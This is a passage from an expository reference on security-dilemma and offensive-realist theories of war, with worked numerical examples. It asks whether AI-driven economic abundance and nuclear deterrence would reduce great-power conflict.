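Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with b = 5 and d = 110. (The numbers are again this reference's own.) Only 5% of possible rivals are committed hawks. But a state with a cost of 8 knows there is at least a 5% chance of facing one, and at p = 0.05 the right-hand side is 10.25. So it arms, as does every state with a cost up to 10.25. A state with a cost of 14 can predict this, so it also arms, because it now faces a 10.25% chance that its rival arms. The threshold rises to 15.8, then to 21.6, and after fifteen rounds it passes 100. The only equilibrium is that everyone arms, though 95% of states would have preferred that nobody did.

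Even if only 1% of states are hawks (b = 1), every state arms after 27 rounds of the same reasoning. A smaller loss (d = 50) can stop this, because some states would then rather be caught unarmed than pay for weapons. The threshold settles at about 9, so only 9% of states arm, and lowering b to 1 as well reduces that to 2%. Reducing greed therefore helps a lot when fear is moderate, but when fear is extreme it doesn't help unless every hawk is removed.

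This contagion needs doubt on both sides. If everyone knew what one state wanted, its rival would have no chain of suspicions to follow, and a very small chance of a hawk would have little effect. This is consistent with the two-type game, where one state's mistrust can be enough to cause a war, because A's mistrust of B in that game starts above the cutoff. In the present case, neither state's direct mistrust is high enough to cause a race by itself, and the race comes entirely from each state's worry about how the other will respond to worry.

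The result also depends on how costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone arms, however small b is, exactly when the share of states with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c for every possible cost c. Evenly spread costs meet this condition whenever d exceeds the highest cost. If nearly all states have a high cost of arming, there are too few reluctant hawks to pass the fear along, and it dies out.

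Abundance could lead more states to arm, because the cost of arming in Baliga and Sjöström's model is what a leader gives up by doing so, and a rich country gives up little. Take the mild case with d = 50 and b = 5, in which 9% of states arm, and let abundance lower the highest cost from 100 to 40. The loss from being caught unarmed, 50, now exceeds every state's cost of arming, so they all arm. Cheaper weapons also create committed hawks, since a state that would not arm at a cost of 8 for an advantage worth 5 might well do so at a cost of 3.

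Real governments probably don't follow such chains of reasoning very far. In the first example, only 16% of states have armed after three rounds, and few cabinets think even that far ahead. But the fear could still spread if governments watched each other arm and reacted year by year. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk between rivals can stop fear from spreading when hawks are rare. They point out that uncertainty can promote peace by restraining greed in situations closer to the game of chicken, where a state backs down if it expects its rival to stand firm.

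### Kydd's case that tragic spirals are rare

Wars between two security-seeking states may still be rare. Kydd argued in his 2005 book that "tragic" spirals, in which both sides want only safety, probably make up a small share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. On his account, most of the mistrust between states that end up fighting is justified.

In one of his models, each state receives a report about its rival's type before it acts, and the report is usually but not always right. An example calculated for this reference shows how his conclusion follows. Suppose one state in five is greedy, reports are right nine times in ten, g = 0.5 and l = 1. A security-seeking state then stays peaceful after a reassuring report and attacks after an alarming one. In 36% of pairs, at least one state is greedy, and all of these pairs end in conflict. In the other 64%, both states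 want only safety, but 19% of these pairs end in conflict because at least one state received a false alarm. These tragic conflicts make up a quarter of all conflicts. If reports are right 99 times in 100, the share falls to about 3%.

The same example strengthens the hopeful case for abundance. Suppose only 2% of states are greedy, all governments know this, and reports are again right nine times in ten. An alarming report now raises a state's mistrust only to 16%, well below its 33% cutoff, so it can stay peaceful even after a false alarm. Making greed rare would therefore prevent some tragic conflicts as well as those driven by greed.

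Kydd's argument relies on states forming their beliefs once and then acting. But real rivals deal with each other for decades, and each treats the other's past actions as evidence about its motives.

### Misread actions and conflict traps

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply to Kydd by letting states misread each other's actions over time. They distinguish mistrust from misperception, which is an error about what a rival did, and from misunderstanding, which is not knowing how the rival has seen one's own behaviour. Taiwan is one of their examples. At a 2022 security conference in Singapore, the American defence secretary said China was changing the status quo, while the Chinese defence minister blamed Taiwanese separatists and outside forces. Most Americans saw Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island as consistent with existing policy, but China saw it as a major escalation.

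In their sequential game, one state moves first and the other responds to what it thinks it saw. It recognises a hostile act every time, but takes a peaceful act for a hostile one with probability π. If the second state answers perceived hostility with hostility, the first will risk a peaceful move only when its mistrust is at or below

1 − l / ((1 − π)(1 + l)).

The cutoff does not depend on g, the gain from attacking, because every attack in this game meets a hostile response rather than a peaceful victim. Reducing the rewards of conquest would therefore not change it. Misreading lowers the cutoff: with l = 9, it is 10% if states never misread each other, 9% if they misread one peaceful act in a hundred, and zero if they misread one in ten.

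When misreading is rare, taking turns is safer than moving at the same time. If the first mover's mistrust is below this cutoff, the equilibrium in which both sides start out hostile disappears, because a peaceful opening will probably get a peaceful response.

Problems arise when the states play this game repeatedly, taking turns to move first. Suppose both want only safety, each begins with 5% mistrust, l = 9, and each misreads one peaceful act in a hundred. State A acts peacefully, but B mistakes the act for a hostile one. Before the act, B put the chance of facing a greedy state at 5%, and the chance of facing a peaceful state and misreading it at just under 1%. B's mistrust therefore jumps to 84%, and it is hostile on its next turn.

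A does not know about the mistake. It sees hostility and considers three explanations: B is greedy, B has misread A, or A is misreading B. The two misreadings are still unlikely, so A's mistrust rises to 73%, far above the 9% cutoff, and A becomes hostile too. From then on, a security-seeking state behaves just as a greedy one would, so neither state learns anything and a single error leaves them in permanent conflict.

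The two states are trapped in the first case because the error is private. If both can see the error, A understands that B's hostility is a response to a false impression and keeps acting peacefully until B reads its actions correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security-seeking states in this situation are certain to settle into peace eventually.

A permanent trap is an extreme result. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider states with short memories, which know how their rival last behaved but not how the quarrel began. After enough time, such a state reasons that some accident was bound to have started a conflict by now, so the present hostility is weak evidence about its rival's motives. It then tries peace again, and conflict comes in cycles. Their example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 until hard-line leaders agreed to share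 power in 1957. The case fits this pattern, but struggles for power could have produced the same record, so it does not test the explanation.

The cycles contradict Kydd's expectation that better information makes tragic conflict rare. This table, also calculated for this reference, applies the formulas to two security-seeking states with l = 9.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Initial mistrust | Rounds from one fresh attempt at peace to the next | Share of rounds with conflict |
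|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 75 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 651 | 27% |
| 1% | 1% | 11 | 6% |

Making misreadings ten times rarer hardly reduces conflict. Wars begin less often, but each lasts much longer, because a hostile act is stronger evidence of bad intent when mistakes are known to be rare. Cutting the initial mistrust from 5% to 1% reduces conflict by about four-fifths. So if abundance satisfied most greedy states, and their rivals knew it, it would do more for peace than a large improvement in surveillance. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears in the long run if both misreading and mistrust approach zero, but not if only misreading does.

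These results assume that states care only about the current round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a leader who looked further ahead might risk one more peaceful gesture in the hope of ending the conflict. Real rivals can also try to talk. The reply to Kydd is best read as showing that tragic conflicts could be common even among rational states with good information, but it doesn't estimate how common they have been.

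### Beyond two types and two actions

James Fearon (2011) criticised the simplifications behind such models in *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions*. Real governments vary in how much they want, and they choose how much to arm, not just whether to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the criticism constructive but keep the simple version because it is easier to extend over time.

Assuming only two types of state clearly affects the answers. Security-seeking states can then ignore a very small number of greedy ones, while with Baliga and Sjöström's many types the same small number can make everyone arm. Allowing only two actions also matters, because a frightened state must either attack or leave itself exposed. A real government could instead buy enough defences to survive a surprise attack but too few to threaten anyone, which in the first game would mean lowering its own l without raising its rival's.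 The cutoffs above are therefore best used to compare situations, not as the odds at which a real government would go to war.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) shows that states may arm heavily even when they have no doubt about each other's motives. In his model, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use weapons to deter attack, to conquer, and to gain more weight in settling other disputes. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gains less from peace, so war becomes somewhat more attractive to it. Its rival then needs more weapons to deter it and also gains less from peace, so the burden of arming grows for both.

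This is a partial answer to Schweller, since perfect knowledge of each other's motives would not end the competition. It also gives abundance a role that the models of mistrust leave out. If a rich country can easily afford a large arsenal, arming reduces the value of peace only slightly, and Fearon's feedback loop should weaken. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a low cost of arming lets fear spread. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the rivals' main problem is the expense of their weapons or uncertainty about what the weapons are for.

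## The claim that every great power must seek more power

In the models of mistrust, a frightened state estimates how likely its rival is to be greedy and stays peaceful if that probability is below the mistrust cutoff. Offensive realists think no government can safely rely on such an estimate, so they conclude that a great power should plan for the worst and gather as much power as it can, even if it is content with what it has. If they are right, AI abundance would not calm the great powers, because the wealth meant to satisfy a rival would also make that rival stronger.

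### From five assumptions to hegemony

John Mearsheimer set out the theory that every great power must seek more power in his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He listed its five assumptions in an interview in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006): no government stands above states, every great power has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain what others intend, states want to survive, and great powers act rationally.

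None of these assumptions makes any state greedy. Mearsheimer agrees with Schweller that states would have nothing to fear if all of them were content and knew it. But he thinks they can't know it, so great powers would still compete, and might fight, even if all of them were satisfied with the status quo.

According to this argument, a state that wrongly trusts a rival has nobody to call for help, so its leaders have to assume the worst about other great powers. The state can then rely only on being stronger than its rivals. On this view, more strength is always safer than less, and the safest position is to be a hegemon, the only great power in its region.

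Kenneth Waltz, whose theory Mearsheimer set out to correct, thought that states should stop at an "appropriate" amount of power, because other states unite against one that seeks more. According to *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002), a long review of the book, Mearsheimer answers that governments can't tell how much power is appropriate, and that what is enough today may be too little later. He concludes that a state with the chance to become a hegemon should take it.

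As Snyder points out, Mearsheimer's great powers expand only when they expect to gain more than they lose, and otherwise wait for a better moment, so they are not constantly at war. Mearsheimer opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and counts it as a case his theory cannot explain. He also thinks that no state can dominate the whole world unless it can devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation.

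### Present and future intentions

A spy or a defector might reveal a rival's present intentions, because somebody in its government holds them and may have written them down. Its intentions in twenty years can't be discovered this way because they don't exist yet. They will depend on leaders who have not taken office and on opportunities that nobody has foreseen. Mearsheimer thinks that states can't be confident about each other's present intentions and that future ones are "almost impossible" to know.

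The idea is much older than offensive realism. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that people sometimes seek more power because they can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more, rather than because they want more pleasure.

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato has made the fullest case that states cannot know even each other's present intentions. The best evidence would be a government's private deliberations, which governments guard closely. Outsiders can observe things like speeches, political systems, weapons and treaties, but these usually fit more than one set of intentions. A greedy state has good reason to sound peaceful, and it may sign an arms treaty because it needs time.

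Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* tests this claim on five pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other:

- Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890
- Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906
- France and Germany from 1919 to 1930
- Japan and the United States from 1919 to 1930
- the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990

He finds that all of them remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security.

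Later history supports the warning about the future. Three of these pairs were at war within 25 years: Germany and Russia, France and Germany, and Japan and the United States. But Britain and the United States became allies. If Britain had kept preparing for the worst in the Americas, it would have had fewer ships to face Germany. Rosato's cases are good evidence that uncertainty is common, but they don't show that assuming the worst is the best response.

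Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gives an example of states that seemed confident that a much stronger power would not threaten them. After the Cold War, the United States had a larger lead over other states than any country in modern history, yet Western Europe and Japan did not build up their forces against it. One explanation is that they had no hope of catching up. Glaser thinks this is incomplete, because a united Europe would have had the resources to do so if it had believed that the United States wanted to control it, and in his view the Europeans knew that it did not.

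Mearsheimer argues that Europe is calm because American troops there make a war between France and Germany unthinkable. He said his theory would be wrong if the troops left and little had changed after ten years. The troops have not fully withdrawn. Still, the governments that host them must have judged that the strongest army in the world would not attack them, and offensive realists say states cannot safely make that kind of judgement.

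### What a rival's abundance would mean

Wealth pays for armies, so an offensive realist has to worry about any rival that is growing richer, whatever that rival wants now. In Drexler's example of a thousandfold increase in resources, B ends up with 200 times what it had, but A, which used to be only as strong as B, now has nine times B's resources. Even equal growth would not reassure an offensive realist, because neither state would become stronger relative to the other.

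Glaser notes that offensive realists favour slowing China's economic growth, while defensive realists prefer more cautious and cooperative policies. Offensive realists would also see sharing the gains from AI with a rival as dangerous, since the rival could spend its share on its military.

Snyder observes that a state that expands to be safe may look just like one that expands for gain. If every great power must seek more power, rivals could learn nothing about a state's motives from its actions, and their mistrust would never fall. Abundance might fully satisfy a greedy state without anyone noticing, because the state would keep seeking power out of fear. Snyder adds that little of the security "dilemma" would remain, because the great powers would all be trying to expand and would be right to fear each other.

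### Possible and probable attack

States don't know what other states intend, but it's doubtful that they must therefore assume the worst. Glaser gives the example of Britain's nuclear arsenal. The United States can't rule out a future threat from it but doesn't prepare for one.

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Brooks distinguished realists who expect states to act on the mere possibility of attack from those who expect them to act on its probability. In the first view, states put military readiness ahead of almost everything else, while in the second they will accept some military risk for a large economic gain if an attack is unlikely. The distinction matters here because AI abundance would be a very large economic gain.

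In the simplest model of mistrust, assuming the worst means setting the probability that the rival is greedy to 100%. A security-seeking state then attacks no matter how much it would gain from peace, so abundance cannot change its decision. If the state instead uses its best estimate of that probability, the value of peace affects its decision.

Offensive realists can reasonably reply that some mistakes are fatal. If a state would lose 999 times the value of peace by being caught off guard, its mistrust cutoff is only 0.1%, even if attacking a peaceful rival is worth nothing. Hardly any government could be 99.9% sure its rival was peaceful, so in this case a state that reasoned from probability would act much like one that reasoned from possibility. Offensive realism is therefore most convincing where a great power could lose everything in a single defeat.

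Snyder argues that Mearsheimer's five assumptions lead to aggression only with an unstated sixth, that states put a very high value on security. A state that valued other things too would stop seeking more security once the gain was worth less than what it had to give up. Waltz thought states would reach that point well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer, by contrast, expects a state far ahead of its rivals to become more aggressive, because it is more able to expand.

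The political scientist Shiping Tang argued in 2008 that there are only two basic positions on states' fear of each other's intentions. Offensive realists hold that states should always assume the worst. Everyone else holds that they should not always do so, and that they can take steps to reduce the uncertainty. According to Tang, neither position can be deduced from anarchy or from the other assumptions that realists share, so each is an extra assumption. Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusion, depending on how one reads them.

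### When restraint is the safer choice

Because of the security dilemma, a military build-up can leave a state less safe. Glaser therefore counts restraint in building forces among the ways a rational state can protect itself, along with arms races and international institutions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is greedy. If the rival is greedy, restraint raises the chance of a disastrous war by 20 percentage points. If the rival is only frightened, a build-up raises that chance by 5 points. Restraint then adds 2 points of risk overall, and a build-up adds 4.5. The build-up is safer only if the chance that the rival is greedy is above 20%. A state that considers only the worst case ignores the risk it creates by arming, which is usually the larger risk when most rivals are not greedy.

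Bids for regional hegemony have also mostly failed. By Mearsheimer's own count, the United States is the only regional hegemon of modern times. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions and were defeated. Mearsheimer regards their policies as rational gambles that failed, and admits that his theory would not hold if such important cases turned out to be irrational.

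In *Realists as Idealists*, his published reply to Glaser, Mearsheimer sets this disagreement aside and accepts for the sake of argument that these states were reckless. He argues that the first state to adopt Glaser's advice would then be living among powers that sometimes start wars they are likely to lose. Deterrence works less well on such powers, and allies may arrive late or behave foolishly themselves. He concludes that this state would be safest if it were much stronger than everyone else, and that it should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might one day make a foolish bid for hegemony.

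Mearsheimer's reply is a strong argument against disarming alone, but its strength depends on how likely other states are to be reckless. He also concedes that it may be rational to act defensively if most or all great powers do the same, and that a first mover's offensive measures could make reckless rivals more aggressive. So if abundance made dangerous states rarer, and other states could tell, the case for restraint would be stronger even by his reasoning.

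*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) explains the record of great-power aggression without assuming that states seek security. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived. Remaining a great power is much harder than surviving, and states with expansionist institutions and beliefs are more likely to reach that rank and keep it. Great powers would then be unusually expansionist for much the same reason that professional basketball players are unusually tall, which is that the sport selects tall people rather than making people taller.

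On this account, a state has to seek more power only if it wants to stay at the top. Rendall expects democracy to weaken the pattern, because voters care a lot about their own security and politicians need their votes. He thinks the older pattern still prevails in some authoritarian great powers. Neither safety nor more goods would do much to satisfy a state whose institutions and ideology favour expansion.

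### Arming without greed or doubt

In Fearon's 2018 model, states arm heavily even when they are neither greedy nor uncertain about each other, because paying for deterrence makes peace worth less to them. Two states would both save money by keeping their forces small, but each must stay strong enough that the other prefers peace to war, a limit Fearon calls the war constraint.

A much simplified version, with numbers invented for this report, shows the mechanism. Two states each have an income of 100 a year, and neither values the other's territory. A state that attacks and wins keeps its own 100 and never has to arm again, but if it loses, it is left with nothing. An attack always succeeds if the defender spends 5 or less on arms, and each unit above 5 lowers the attacker's chance of winning by two percentage points.

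If neither state arms, neither attacks, because peace gives each the full 100. Now suppose each spends 2 to gain some leverage in a dispute over fishing rights.

| Each state's spending on arms | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Spending needed to deter the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 6 |
| 6 | 94 | 98 | 8 |
| 8 | 92 | 94 | 9 |
| 9 | 91 | 92 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

When each state spends 2, an attack is worth slightly more than peace, because the winner would no longer have to spend anything. Each must therefore spend 6 to deter the other. But a state that spends 6 has only 94 left in peace, so it becomes harder to deter. Spending rises until each state spends 10, five times the original level, though neither is greedy and neither has misjudged the other.

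The states in this example stop arming once each can deter the other, unlike those in Mearsheimer's theory. Abundance might make that deterrence easier to afford. If incomes rose to 1,000 and the same weapons still gave the same protection, spending would settle at about 5.3, or half of one per cent of income. But richer rivals can also afford larger attacking forces. If the cost of an adequate defence rose as fast as income, each state would still have to spend a tenth of its income.

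### Nuclear deterrence in a world of advanced AI

A state that trusts nobody could still feel fairly safe if no rival could conquer it. James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons already give great powers this protection and that AI is unlikely to take it away. His chapter appears in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

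Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can do so even while its own army is losing. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, yet its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would give a country no meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

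AI could undermine nuclear deterrence only if it let a state destroy a rival's arsenal in one strike or stop nearly every weapon launched in return. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks.

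He thinks near-perfect defence is even less likely. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. American work on missile defences is apparently part of the reason Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, which such defences could not stop.

Fearon's argument is harder to apply if AI can do things that nobody has thought of. He admits he has no answer to a system that could brainwash the people who control a country's weapons, though he thinks this ability would create far bigger problems than a nuclear imbalance. His other replies mostly assume that the threatened state has time to respond. Forethought's suggestion that a superintelligent system might quickly disarm every other power would be more worrying if the advance were sudden and secret. Fearon expects delays even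 then, because people still have to build new weapons and reorganise armed forces around them.

He also expects some danger even without a successful disarming strike. States that thought their arsenals were becoming vulnerable would build more weapons or adopt riskier ways of controlling them, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

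If Fearon is right, great powers may already have the security that abundance can't provide. In Drexler's example, a state with 100 units and a secure arsenal would not be at the mercy of a rival with 900. It could let the rival grow much richer without having to trust it, which would make proposals to share the gains from AI unequally easier to accept. Mearsheimer himself counts a country as a modern great power only if it has a nuclear deterrent. By that definition, every great power today has a protection against conquest that earlier ones could get only from armies and allies, so it is much less clear why any of them must become a hegemon to survive.

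Offensive realists can point out that nuclear states have gone on competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did long after each could destroy the other. Mearsheimer thinks that most American policy in the Cold War fits his theory. But the two states may have competed because their leaders doubted that their deterrents were secure, or because the leaders wanted things other than survival, such as influence over other countries. Abundance would do little to reduce that doubt, and it could help with the other aims only if a larger economy could supply what the leaders wanted.

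Nuclear deterrence does little for countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and a nuclear state may still lose territory it does not consider vital. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. In a crisis over Taiwan, a country whose wealth had bought it better conventional forces might still back down before a poorer one that was willing to run a greater nuclear risk.

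## Whether greed is for things that can be produced

Offensive realists trace most aggression to fear, while Schweller traces it to greed. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he argued that theorists had studied states that want to avoid losses and neglected states that want gains. If greedy states start most major conflicts, abundance could prevent many wars, provided those states want things an economy can produce.

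Schweller classified states by how much they would sacrifice to defend what they have and how much they would sacrifice to gain more. "Lions" would sacrifice a lot to keep what they have but little to gain more, and "lambs" would sacrifice little for either. "Jackals" and "wolves" both want more, but a jackal also values what it already has, so it waits for an easy opportunity, while a wolf will risk everything. Italy behaved like a jackal in June 1940, when it declared war on France only after the German army had nearly won. A state acting out of fear would have had more reason to help France against Germany, the stronger side.

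By this measure, abundance should work best on jackals, because a state with a booming economy has more to lose in a war. It should work worst on wolves, of which Nazi Germany is the standard example. But these labels are easier to apply after a war than before it, because a state later judged a wolf may have looked like a jackal for years. A rival government would do better to ask what a greedy state wants, since it can sometimes learn that in advance.

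### What greedy states want

One test is whether the state would accept a substitute. A government that wants oil can burn oil from anywhere or switch to another source of energy, but a government that wants a lost province back will not accept equally productive land elsewhere.

| Aim | Would a substitute do? | Likely effect of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Income, energy, food, most materials | Usually | Weakens the reason to seize them |
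| A particular territory | Only if the state wants it for what it yields | Little effect on claims based on history, religion or kinship |
| Rank | No, since only one state can be first | Little direct effect, but uneven growth can upset the ranking |
| Deference from others | No, since somebody else has to give way | Little effect |
| Spreading an ideology | Wealth is a means to this aim | More money for aid, propaganda and arms |

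Conquests often serve several aims. When Frederick the Great took Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, he gained a rich province and also brought Prussia closer to great-power status. States also sometimes seize resources for security, because they fear being cut off from them. So we can't reliably infer a state's motive from the kind of thing it takes.

Resource-rich land may not even attract more territorial claims. *Resources and Territorial Claims* uses geocoded data on claims in South America from 1830 to 2001 and finds that states were less likely to claim land with oil or minerals. The proposed explanation is that oil and mining need a lot of capital, so people within the claiming state argue over who would get the profits, which makes it harder for leaders to build broad support for the claim. The finding covers one continent with relatively few large wars of conquest, and it concerns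 claims, which require much less of a state than invasions do. Still, it is some evidence against the assumption that governments mostly want land for its resources.

### Why conquest may pay less as economies grow

Other research does find a link between land, wealth and conflict, but the link depends on the economy of the potential conqueror. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, argue that states want territory more when they get more of their income from land rents, meaning income from owning land and the resources in it. A country that earns its income by producing goods has less to gain from more territory.

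They measured this dependence over 200 years and compared it with military competition over territory. Dependence on land consistently predicted territorial competition across 160 regression models, in both democracies and autocracies. The share of land-dependent states fell over that period, which could help explain why large conquests have become rarer.

A pattern that holds across 160 models probably doesn't depend on one choice of control variables. But the models all draw on the same history, so they are not 160 independent tests, and land dependence was correlated with many other factors. For instance, aristocrats dominated the diplomacy of many agrarian states, and they cared about honour as well as rents. The result for democracies and autocracies shows that regime type alone doesn't explain the link, but differences in what ruling classes valued still might.

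Greedy states may also come to want different things as their economies change. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, argue that states which depend less on land rents become less interested in controlling territory and more interested in access to distant markets. Seeking market access is a less violent aim than annexation, but a state that wants to secure distant markets may still want a navy, bases and influence over foreign governments.

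In *Crude Calculations* (2021), Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz try to explain a harder case, why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones whose wealth would be easy to extract. They argue that productivity affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways. A productive country gives up more when it uses people and capital for conquest instead of production, but it can usually field a better army.

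The opportunity cost of soldiers can determine whether holding territory is profitable. Suppose an oil region would yield $50 billion a year after extraction costs, and holding it takes 200,000 soldiers. A poor country that gives up $20,000 a year for each soldier forgoes $4 billion and nets $46 billion. A rich country that gives up $400,000 for each forgoes $80 billion and loses $30 billion.

AI abundance might reverse this, because advanced AI would make many kinds of work cheap, whereas past growth made people's time expensive. If machines could police the region for $20,000 a year per soldier replaced, the rich country would also make $46 billion. But the gain would matter much less to it, because $46 billion is 4.6% of a $1 trillion income and only 0.0046% of an income a thousand times larger. Conquest would be cheap but would add almost nothing to the country's wealth, so a government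 that still wanted the region would probably want it for some other reason.

### Whether modern economies can be looted

Peter Liberman, however, concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror could profit from occupying an industrial society. He studied Western Europe under Nazi Germany, Japan's colonies and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe, among other cases. Modern populations had a lot to lose, and most people kept working when resistance became dangerous, so repression took fewer resources than believers in popular resistance had supposed.

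His cases are good evidence that industrial wealth does not vanish when an invader arrives, but weaker evidence that conquest is profitable overall, because a profitable occupation can be part of a ruinous war. Germany extracted a great deal from France but ended the war defeated, partitioned and in ruins.

Production has also changed since the 1940s. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) argues that multinational firms have spread production over many countries and that advanced economies depend more on knowledge. A conqueror might capture a factory but not the foreign suppliers, designers and investors who made it valuable.

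AI could weaken this protection. A country that used AI to make nearly everything at home would no longer depend on foreign suppliers, and neither would whoever captured it. Its automated factories would also have no workers who could strike. Liberman's finding could therefore fit an automated economy better than the present one. The defender might be able to lock or destroy the factories, leaving a conqueror less to take, but nobody has yet had to test the necessary engineering in a war.

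### When abundance would make land more valuable

Land could also become more important if AI multiplied everything else. In the example below, the share of national income going to land (including mines and sites for power stations) starts at 5%, and AI multiplies all other inputs by a thousand. The numbers are illustrative and come from a standard production function in which the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily other inputs can replace land, is either 0.5 or 2.

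| | National income | Share going to land | Extra income from doubling the country's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 5% | 3–4% |
| After, if other inputs replace land poorly | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| After, if other inputs replace land easily | 906 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land becomes the bottleneck. Income rises only twentyfold, and a state could then nearly double it by doubling its territory. Even with the utility function used earlier, u = −1/c, under which extra income quickly loses value, doubling the territory is worth 0.025 both before and after the growth, so the growth does not reduce the temptation to take land.

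When other inputs replace land easily, the same gain falls from 0.04 to almost nothing. Drexler's argument is about increases on this second scale, and an economy could hardly grow a thousandfold on fixed territory if land were a tight constraint. His case against fighting over resources is therefore fairly safe if growth is that large. A smaller boom, limited by sites for power stations or deposits of certain metals, could leave states wanting land as much as ever. *Productive Pacifists* also implies that a state whose economy came to depend mainly on land rents might seek more territory.

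### What Lebow's count of wars found

These studies concern what conquest is worth, but leaders may go to war for other reasons. Richard Ned Lebow tried to count the motives for war in *The Past and Future of War* (2010). He listed interstate wars since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He used histories and some primary documents to judge who started each war and why. He recorded 107 motives for the 94 wars on his list because some wars had several.

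| Motive of the state that started the war | Times recorded | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Interest (wealth) | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Standing played a part in about two-thirds of the wars, and wealth in fewer than one in ten. Standing was recorded as a motive in 21 of 24 wars in the nineteenth century and 17 of 31 in the twentieth, when security became a more common motive. Nearly all wars of revenge were attempts to regain territory lost in an earlier war, so most of them were also over something that can't be manufactured.

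Most wars for wealth came before 1800. Lebow's explanation, which he repeats in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013), is that rulers once thought the world's wealth was finite, so one country could gain only at another's expense. Once they understood that trade and technology could increase the total, they largely stopped fighting for riches. This supports Drexler's basic idea, but it also suggests that ordinary economic growth, and the discovery that it was possible, had already removed much of the motive that abundance is supposed to remove.

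Lebow attributes the change to ideas rather than material conditions. That is hard to establish because Adam Smith's economics and the Industrial Revolution arrived at about the same time.

### How far to trust the count

The motives for wars are easy to miscode. The historian Blainey doubted that any study of war aims would find useful patterns. Lebow replies that he is counting motives, not aims, and that one aim can serve several motives. The reply is fair, but it makes his task harder, because governments announce their aims more often than their motives. A ruler who demands a province may want its taxes, its fortresses or the glory of taking it, and the demand looks the same in each case.

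Lebow was also testing his own theory, that people seek self-esteem partly through the success of their country. He tried to compensate by favouring other motives where he could. He recorded any war fought to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a security war, and he gave security and standing equal weight in the First World War although he thinks standing mattered more. Another scholar might still read the same histories differently. His totals vary within the paper, with eight or nine wars for wealth and 18 or 19 for security, but the differences are too small to affect the ranking.

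Wealth would rank first only if many cases had been misjudged. If 28 of the 62 entries for standing were really about wealth, wealth would overtake standing by 36 to 34. If a third of the 62 were, wealth would account for about 27% of all motives, which is no longer negligible.

A more serious problem is that the count gives every war the same weight. Lebow estimates that nine very large wars caused about 90% of the deaths in wars involving great powers over the last five centuries. Several of these are among the hardest to classify, so the count gives only limited help with the wars that mattered most. Lebow lists the early coalitions against revolutionary France under security, and the First World War under both security and standing. He puts Hitler's wars against Western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation.

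Hitler's case is especially relevant to abundance because he wanted farmland and raw materials. In *Mein Kampf* he considered ways of feeding a growing population without conquest, including higher yields at home and exports to pay for imported food. He rejected them in favour of new land in the east because of his beliefs about race, struggle and self-sufficiency. Production could have met the material need, since West Germany later became far richer than Nazi Germany on much less territory.

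The count also covers only the states that started wars. Lebow points out that security was certainly a main concern for the states they attacked, which fits Schweller's view that greedy states frighten everybody else. The count doesn't show that fear is unimportant, since fear can also produce arms races and crises that never become wars.

### Rank as a positional good

Rank is a positional good, meaning its value lies in having more of it than others. If two rivals each become a thousand times richer, one can still rank second.

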